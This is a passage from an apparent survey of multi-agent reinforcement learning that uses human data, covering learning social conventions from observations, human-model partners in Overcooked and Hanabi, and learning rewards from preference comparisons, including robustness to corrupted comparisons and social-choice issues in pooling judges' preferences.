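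The improving teachers did badly because their first lessons taught both pupils to defect, and tit-for-tat responds to defection by defecting. Once the teachers had switched to tit-for-tat, they faced a co-player that had just defected, so they demonstrated more defection. With five teaching rounds in every 30, the switch was complete after roughly 550 rounds, which left more than 3,000 rounds with a fully informed teacher. The extra lessons rarely helped because they seldom included a response to cooperation. A teacher that occasionally cooperated after mutual defection would at least have shown its pupil a way to end it.

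Early mistakes mattered less with a co-player that learned by itself. Pupils that only copied an informed or an improving teacher led this co-player to cooperate in every run, whereas pupils that weighed their lessons from an informed teacher did so in six of ten runs. Consistent tit-for-tat seems easier to learn from than a policy that keeps changing. But the copying pupils also kept cooperating some of the time with a co-player that chose gates at random, although reciprocity brings no benefit there. The pupils that weighed their lessons learned to defect against it.

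The results depend on the co-player as well as the teacher. Real teachers may be harder to learn from than these programs, which never got lost. The description of each situation given to the pupils also included both agents' gates from the previous round, and the pupils could not have learned tit-for-tat without that memory.

### Learning which convention to follow

Agents that have learned to work together may still fail in a new group. Cars trained together in a simulator can learn to avoid one another by all driving on the left, but this convention fails in a country where people drive on the right. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) give the learner a few observations of the group it is about to join. They assume that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium, so the learner only needs the observations to identify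 which one.

During self-play in the simulator, each agent *i* tries to maximise

expected return + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

The sum runs over the observed situations *s* and the actions *a* that a member of the group took there, and λ is the weight on matching those actions. An observed action contributes −0.69 if the agent gives it a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if the agent gives it a probability of 0.9. Driving on the left and driving on the right bring the same return, so even this small difference can determine which one the agent learns. The agents learn everything else, such as how to reach a destination, by practising with one another.

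Permanently forcing agents to match the observations can create undesirable stable outcomes. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn one point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are all A and all B. If one agent must always choose A, it also becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Reward shaping that changes the equilibria carries the same risk. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that gradually reducing λ to zero avoids this problem, although a constant λ worked in their tests.

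They also prove that observations help under a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. The proof covers games where a player that moves closer to a convention never gives its partner reason to move further from it. In these games, starting the players with the observed actions never shrinks the set of initial policies that lead to the group's convention, and some observations enlarge it.

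The experiments used three simulated groups:

- In a traffic game, ten agents drove to destinations on a grid and lost points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer to learn the right convention, but far too few to learn to drive by cloning alone.
- In a language game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Cloning worked for the speaker, which only has to match three landmarks to symbols. It failed for the listener, which also has to learn to move, but a fairly small number of observations was enough when combined with self-play.
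- In a stag hunt on a grid, plants were worth 1 and a stag was worth 5 to each hunter if both reached it together. Ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations of agents that did hunt, newcomers often learned to hunt too.

In the stag hunt, the most striking case, observations led agents to an outcome that was better for everyone and that they had not found alone. However, to train the stag hunters that these agents observed, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs. The three groups included no people, and the agents had no reason to defect.

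Each observation in this method pairs an action with the situation that prompted it. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) note that such pairs can be hard to collect. A visitor to England, for example, can see which side of the road people drive on without knowing everything each driver was reacting to. Their method adds a third term to the objective, which uses actions recorded without their situations. A second neural network, the adversary, learns to tell the agent's actions from the group's, and the agent learns to act in ways the adversary can't distinguish from the group's.

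Knowing how often a group uses each action rules out many policies. With two actions and ten equally common situations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that never randomise. Only 252 of them use each action half the time, and only ten use a given action nine times out of ten. The adversary cannot determine which action belongs to which situation, so the agent still needs a few complete observations.

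The experiments fit this account. In a game where a speaker guided a partner to a fixed target, the adversary gave no clear advantage with zero or one complete observation, but a significant one with two to four. In each of their three tests, Tucker and colleagues found a point where the method did as well as other methods that had twice as many complete observations. But each test also used thousands of incomplete observations. With too few of these, the adversary pushes the agent towards a narrow set of actions and makes it perform worse.

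### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to recordings of real drivers. They first trained a clone on a small amount of driving and then froze it. A new policy learned to drive by self-play with PPO, with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training objective also penalized differences between the new policy's action probabilities and the clone's.

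Lerer and Peysakhovich's extra term applies only in situations someone observed. Cornelisse and colleagues could apply their penalty in any situation the learner reached, including those no recorded driver had been in, because a clone makes a prediction in any situation. The learner gathered 20 billion steps of simulated experience, or about 63 years of driving.

For the test, the policy drove one car in 10,000 new traffic scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

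| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play alone** | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| **Self-play with clone** | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| **Self-play with clone** | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| **Self-play with clone** | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| **Self-play with clone** | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
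| **Imitation** | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The share of successful drives hardly changed because the cars left the road more often. In one example, the policy trained by self-play alone squeezed through narrow gaps, while the one trained with the clone waited for others to pass.

The recorded road users could not react to the car, so the test measures whether the car fits in with human traffic, not whether people and cars can adjust to each other. The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human input, because Cornelisse and colleagues took the roads, starting positions and destinations for self-play from the full set of recordings.

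### Training with a model of the partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group has settled on an equilibrium, which isn't true of people who are still learning a game or who make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in their Overcooked study. They used recordings only to build a model of the human cook, then trained an agent by PPO to maximize its reward with that model as its partner. Training began with self-play and gradually switched to the model, which worked better than using the model from the start.

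"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested agents in a cooking game based on Overcooked. It used about 16 recorded games between people for each kitchen, split in half. A model trained to imitate the players in one half served as the training partner, and a model trained on the other half served as the test partner. When cooking with the test partner, agents trained by self-play had trouble matching even a model that only imitated people. Agents trained alongside the first imitation model did better than both.

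Paired with real people, these agents clearly beat self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and did about as well in the other two. In some kitchens, a person and one of these agents earned more than two people did. Unlike the self-play agents, these agents used both pots and often let their partner choose which way to walk around the corridor. The benefit was smaller in the two kitchens where the clone predicted people poorly.

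A faulty model of human play can also do harm. The clones sometimes repeated the same action endlessly, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them act at random when stuck. An agent that planned ahead using one clone got caught in loops when it cooked with the other. The clones never learned during a game, so agents trained with them had no practice with partners that adapt.

The clones may instead have helped because their erratic play exposed the agents to more situations, not because they resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a population of other agents should also have made agents more robust, but agents trained that way had much the same difficulties as self-play agents. Newer results give the idea more support. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with a variety of deliberately imperfect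 simulated partners coordinated well with real people in the same five kitchens. Varied partners may therefore replace some of the human data, at least in a game this simple.

### Stand-ins for people in tests

Researchers now also commonly use clones in place of people to test trained agents. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) traces the practice to the Overcooked study and attributes its spread to the cost of testing with people. Some of these clones are built from very little data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* rightly keeps separate recordings for the test partner, but this leaves five games for each of four kitchens and three for the fifth. A good score with such a partner may reflect the habits of a few players.

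In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built better-founded test partners for the card game Hanabi. Self-play agents can average 24.61 out of 25 points with their usual partners, but they often fail with new ones because they rely on private meanings for hints. The researchers trained clones of human players on more than 147,000 games from one website, then improved them by self-play with a penalty, like the one used for driving, for drifting away from human play.

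They released only 3,079 games for others to learn from and kept the test partners on their own server so that nobody could train against them. Entrants must register each test in advance and then play 1,000 games. Methods with no human data, methods that used the released games, and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 all left much room for improvement. All the recorded players followed variants of one set of published conventions, so the challenge measures how well an agent plays with that community, not with Hanabi players in general.

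### How much recorded play is enough

Twenty observations were enough in the traffic game, but for some populations no amount of data would be enough. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) prove what an agent can and cannot learn by watching members of a population interact. Two players repeat a game with *N* actions for *T* rounds. Each has a private type that determines its payoffs, much as an experienced surgeon might prefer a fast operation and a novice a cautious one. The agent studies *K* recorded interactions and then meets a new partner of unknown type. It aims for the partner to do about as well as the partner would with another member of the population.

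The proofs use two assumptions about the population:

- Its members are consistent if each earns nearly as much, against any partner, as the best single action would have earned in hindsight.
- They are compatible if any two of them do about as well together as in some equilibrium of a single round that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

These assumptions describe coordination better than they describe social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so a population that always defects meets both conditions.

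Consistency alone is not enough, even with unlimited recordings. If each player's payoff depends only on what its partner does, a player's own actions don't affect its payoff and may not reveal what it wants. An agent facing a new partner can then only guess what that partner wants, and may be wrong half the time.

Compatibility alone leads to a different problem, because members might begin with a secret handshake, in which each plays a random sequence of actions and expects a particular reply. If the reply is wrong, they punish the other player for the rest of the game. With ten possible actions in each of six rounds, there are a million sequences, and an agent has learned the right replies only to the sequences in its recordings. The number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the length of the handshake.

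A population that is both consistent and compatible can still use a handshake, as long as the handshake takes up only a small part of the game, so the worst case remains exponential. But the agent no longer has to imitate a member of the population for all *T* rounds. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues have it imitate for the first *m* rounds, long enough for the two players to reveal their types and start coordinating. The agent then picks one of its partner's actions, with probability proportional to how often the partner used it, and calculates how often it played each of its own actions in the rounds where the partner took that action. It plays that mixture for the rest of the game, and a consistent partner will learn to respond well to it.

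The error from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(m + 1)) × m × log K / K

With two actions, about 87,000 recorded interactions bring this below 0.1 for three rounds of imitation, and about 540,000 do so for four rounds. Imitating throughout a long game would require far more. These figures are upper limits, so fewer recordings may be enough in practice. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did not test the method in experiments.

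The traffic game needed so few observations because the newcomer knew the rewards and could practise in a simulator. Self-play there had already narrowed the possibilities to keeping left or keeping right.

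## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

A judge who compares two recordings of behaviour only has to recognise which is better. Demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, and giving live approval requires watching the agents train. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short stretches of a single agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to behave in ways they preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings. But each comparison provides little information, and the two recordings have to be roughly comparable.

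### From judgements to rewards

With several agents, the method has four steps:

1. Record trajectories, which are sequences of states and joint actions.
2. Ask a judge which of two trajectories is better, either for each agent separately or for the group.
3. Fit a reward function that explains the answers.
4. Train the agents on the learned reward.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. Let R(τ) be the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of trajectory τ. The probability that the judge prefers τ to τ′ is then

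P(τ preferred to τ′) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))

Suppose one recording shows a round of the prisoner's dilemma in which both agents cooperate and earn 3 each. In a second recording, only the first agent defects, so it earns 5 and its co-player earns 0. A judge who considers only the first agent's reward prefers the second recording with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%. A judge who considers only the co-player's reward prefers the first recording with probability e³/(e³ + e⁰), or 95%. A judge who considers the total reward compares 6 with 5 and prefers the first recording with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%.

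Fitting the reward reverses this calculation. If 88 of 100 answers favour one recording, the best estimate of the difference in reward is log(88/12), or about 2. The fit depends only on this difference, so rewards of 3 and 5 fit the answers as well as 103 and 105.

### Why recordings of good behaviour are not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked which recordings agents need to learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Earlier work had shown that a single agent needs only recordings that cover the best policy, because it can avoid anything they do not show and still do as well as possible.

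With several agents, recordings of an equilibrium alone cannot show whether an agent would earn more by departing from it. The table shows two games in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the first cooperates** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Only the second cooperates** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
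| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In the second game, cooperating is always better, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. If the recordings show only rounds in which both agents choose the same action, each agent's judge prefers mutual cooperation 88% of the time in either game. Collecting more of these comparisons would not show whether an agent gains by defecting while the other cooperates.

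Zhang and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of games. They also prove that agents can find an approximate equilibrium if the recordings cover one equilibrium and every way a single agent could depart from it. This condition, called unilateral coverage, requires far less than recording everything. In a one-round game with five agents and eight actions each, an equilibrium without randomness and all its single-agent departures make up only 36 of the 32,768 joint actions.

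The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, which need not be cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, perfect data about each agent's own preferences would lead the agents to defect.

### Testing different mixtures of recordings

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on the sum of the learned rewards, which gave the agents a common goal. Their experiments used Overcooked and three simpler tasks. In one of these, called Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. The researchers simulated the judges by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the agents' actual returns.

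The recordings came from teams of experts, expert teams with one member replaced by a weaker player, teams of weaker players, and teams that acted at random. The table shows average returns for agents trained with value decomposition networks, a centralised method.

| Recordings | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts only** | −29.0 | 3 |
| **Three quarters experts, one quarter random** | −18.8 | 35 |
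| **Half experts, one quarter with one weaker player, one quarter random** | −18.8 | 222 |
| **Equal parts of all four** | −18.9 | 239 |

Recordings of experts alone were nearly useless in Reference and Overcooked. Comparing recordings that are about equally good reveals little about what makes behaviour good. Adding random play fixed this in Reference. In Overcooked, performance rose sharply only when the recordings included teams with one weaker player, as the theorem would suggest, but it was the only one of the four tasks where those recordings helped so much. The mixture of recordings made almost no difference in a task where agents spread out over landmarks, and in a chasing game the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

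Even with good recordings, the researchers needed two further techniques, one of which smooths the reward over time. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only a trajectory's total reward, so a reward of 10 on the last of 100 steps fits as well as 0.1 on every step, although agents learn more easily from the steady reward. The model can also learn to reward irrelevant habits that happen to identify experts. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised the squared change in reward from one step to the next. This raised the return in Reference from −21.9 to −18.9 and helped a little in the spreading task, but not in the other two tasks.

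The second technique discourages agents from doing things that are rare in the recordings, where the learned reward may be badly wrong. The researchers trained a policy π_b to imitate the recorded teams and added

β log π_b(a | s)

to the reward, with a lower limit of −10. In Overcooked, agents earned nothing at β = 0 or 0.1, about 150 at β = 1, and about 240 at β = 10 or 100. At β = 100, any joint action to which the imitating policy gives a probability below about 90% receives the full penalty. Some of the success may therefore come from copying the recordings rather than from the learned reward, even though copying alone had failed in other experiments with demonstrations.

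### Corrupted comparisons

Judges make mistakes, and someone may tamper with their answers. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can inspect all the comparisons and change a fraction ε of them in any way.

Changing a few comparisons can do a lot of harm if the recordings rarely show an important situation. Suppose only 12 of 1,000 comparisons involve an agent defecting against a cooperator. An attacker who changes 1% of the data could reverse ten of these and make defection appear to lower the agent's reward when it actually raises it.

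Nika and colleagues first estimate each agent's reward with a fitting method that limits the influence of corrupted data. They then seek the joint policy with the smallest Nash gap, which is the total that agents could gain if each changed only its own policy. If the recordings cover every feature that affects rewards, the error caused by corruption grows almost in proportion to ε. With only unilateral coverage, their bound on this error grows with √ε, so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% halves the bound instead of cutting it to about a quarter.

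These worst-case bounds can be very loose. The full bound for the case with the best coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the game. Finding the policy with the smallest gap is also impractical, so Nika and colleagues offer a faster method that keeps the √ε guarantee. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may follow a common random plan and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it.

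### A separate judge for each agent

One person may find it too hard to judge a whole team whose members have different jobs. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own judge, who decides which of two short stretches of play better reflects that agent's contribution. Their method, MAGPIE, fits one reward model per agent, adds up the rewards and trains the team on the total with QMIX. It collects new comparisons as the agents improve, to keep the models accurate for the situations the agents now reach.

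Mu and colleagues prove that if the reward models match the judges' preferences perfectly, a joint policy that maximises the total is a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward. If each model is off by at most *e* per step, no agent can improve the total by more than

2ne/(1 − γ)

where *n* is the number of agents. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 6. For comparison, the highest possible total is 300 if each agent can earn at most 1 per step. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

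The proof assumes that a judge prefers a change in an agent's behaviour only if it helps the whole team, and that the agent's gain exceeds any loss to the others. Both assumptions fail in the prisoner's dilemma if judges consider only their own agent. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 3. The guarantee therefore applies to agents with different roles but not to agents with conflicting interests.

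MAGPIE performed nearly as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, both in three small coordination tasks and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. On the production line, three agents controlled the speed of successive stages and had to balance output, energy use and overflowing buffers. MAGPIE also beat two methods that used a single judgement of the whole team. But whenever the separate judges disagreed, the researchers gave those two methods a random answer to imitate an overwhelmed person. This put the two methods at a disadvantage, and it is unknown how large that disadvantage would be with real people.

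The comparisons came from hand-written scoring rules, not human judges. For example, the rule for the production line's final stage rewarded finished phones and penalised overflow. Someone therefore still had to define good behaviour numerically, which comparisons are meant to make unnecessary. Using human judges would also take a lot of work, since each round of feedback required 300 comparisons per agent.

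### One judgement for the whole group

In a social dilemma, a judge can instead compare outcomes for the group. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, using Harvest, where agents can destroy a shared supply of apples. The judge was a program that compared whole episodes by collective return, equality, sustainability or peace. A single reward model was trained on these comparisons to predict a reward from one agent's observation and action, and all the agents then learned from it by independent PPO.

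PPO agents rewarded for their own apples emptied the orchard and never recovered. Agents trained on the learned reward avoided this. When the researchers judged episodes by collective return multiplied by equality, the agents also shared the apples more equally.

Judging whole episodes brings back the credit assignment problem. If an episode goes badly, an agent that held back gets the same verdict as one that stripped the trees. Caftory and colleagues tried two solutions. One fitted the sum of all agents' predicted rewards to the verdict, while the other applied the verdict to each agent's trajectory separately. Only the first clearly learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one near other apples, which matters because apples regrow faster when others are nearby. Neither version consistently improved group outcomes.

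The program also supplied more information than a person who only picks the better episode. The method gave more weight to comparisons in which the two scores were further apart.

### Ranking harvests by resilience

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked trajectories by how well a group coped with a disruption. They recorded 500 trajectories of 1,000 steps, in which two agents moved at random around a small grid with 16 apples. Some of the apples disappeared halfway through each trajectory.

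A formula then scored each trajectory against an undisturbed one on four measures: how much each agent ate, how many apples were left, how unequally the agents ate, and how long they went without food. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

The researchers used the ranking to learn a reward and compared three reward structures:

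- **Individual:** each agent received 1 for every apple it ate.
- **Resilience only:** both agents received the learned reward.
- **Hybrid:** each agent received the learned reward plus a reward for its own apples.

Some of the learned rewards made agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them. The researchers therefore chose a hybrid reward that did well on several measures. Its learned part was a weighted sum of six hand-picked features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. They fitted this part by requiring better trajectories to receive more reward by a set margin, rather than with the Bradley-Terry formula.

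In 500 test episodes with three kinds of disruption, two of them new, agents with the hybrid reward ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. They also ate more in total than PPO agents with individual rewards, QMIX agents or random agents. They were significantly more resilient than the PPO and random agents, but not than the QMIX agents.

The researchers repeated the procedure on a larger grid with four agents and three trees. The table shows averages over 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

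| | Resilience | Apples eaten | Episode length | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hybrid reward** | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| **Individual reward** | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| **Random actions** | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The hybrid agents ate significantly more and made the apples last longer than agents with individual rewards did. The two groups did not differ significantly in resilience, the quality used for the ranking.

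The experiment is encouraging because ranking the recorded agents' behaviour was enough to learn a useful reward, even though none of them knew how to cooperate. Imitating them would have reproduced their random behaviour. However, much of the knowledge came from the designers, who chose the features. With only 500 trajectories, models without hand-picked features did worse.

The results provide little evidence about whether people could produce such a ranking. The formula was always consistent, and it used the whole map, the time the disruption began and an undisturbed run for comparison. A person would have to weigh hunger against inequality by eye. Even a perfectly consistent judge would need about 3,800 comparisons to put 500 trajectories in order, although fewer might be enough to find six weights.

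### Programs in place of people

None of these multi-agent experiments used human judges. Zhang and colleagues simulated judges with random errors, while Mu and colleagues, Caftory and colleagues and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used scoring rules. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that using scoring rules greatly simplifies the problem, because real feedback is noisy, inconsistent and dependent on context.

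The studies that did use people show that people can supply comparisons, but not how well they would judge several agents learning at once. Christiano and colleagues trained single agents. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converted live feedback from individual evaluators into comparisons, fitted a reward model for each evaluator and combined the models by voting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

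### Whose preferences count

When interests conflict, honest judges will disagree even if they make no mistakes. Halpern (2026) points out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat this disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. The learned reward is then a collective decision, made by a rule that nobody may have chosen.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) finds that the best Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks options in the same order as a Borda count, in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose five people each own an agent in a shared orchard. Under plan A, three agents take nearly all the apples. Plans B and C both divide the apples equally, but C allows a smaller harvest. Three owners rank the plans A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.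 Plan B wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for C, although a majority prefers A.

This assumes the owners compare every pair equally often. If they compare only A with B, plan A wins. Whoever selects the recordings can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

Pooling answers creates further problems. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), if the reward is a weighted sum of features, even an optimally fitted one can rank one option above another when everyone prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that labels from an unrepresentative group of workers do not reveal what society prefers.

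Learning a separate reward for each agent keeps the disagreement visible, but adding the rewards up can still be unfair because the Bradley-Terry formula treats inconsistent answers as weak preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator raises one agent's reward by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, so the group loses 1. If the second agent's judge is distracted and gives the expected answer 73% of the time instead of 95%, the learned loss falls from 3 to 1, and exploitation appears to benefit the group by 1.

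*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) combines rewards in other ways. It learns a reward for each party, then looks for a policy that serves them all. It considers three objectives, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026). The utilitarian objective maximises the sum of the parties' returns, the Nash objective favours a high product of them, and the egalitarian objective maximises the lowest return. Each objective can favour a different plan, as in this example with two agents.

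| Returns | Sum | Product | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 and 1** | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| **6 and 3** | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| **4 and 4** | 8 | 16 | **4** |

More comparisons would make the estimated returns more accurate, but someone would still have to choose between the three plans.
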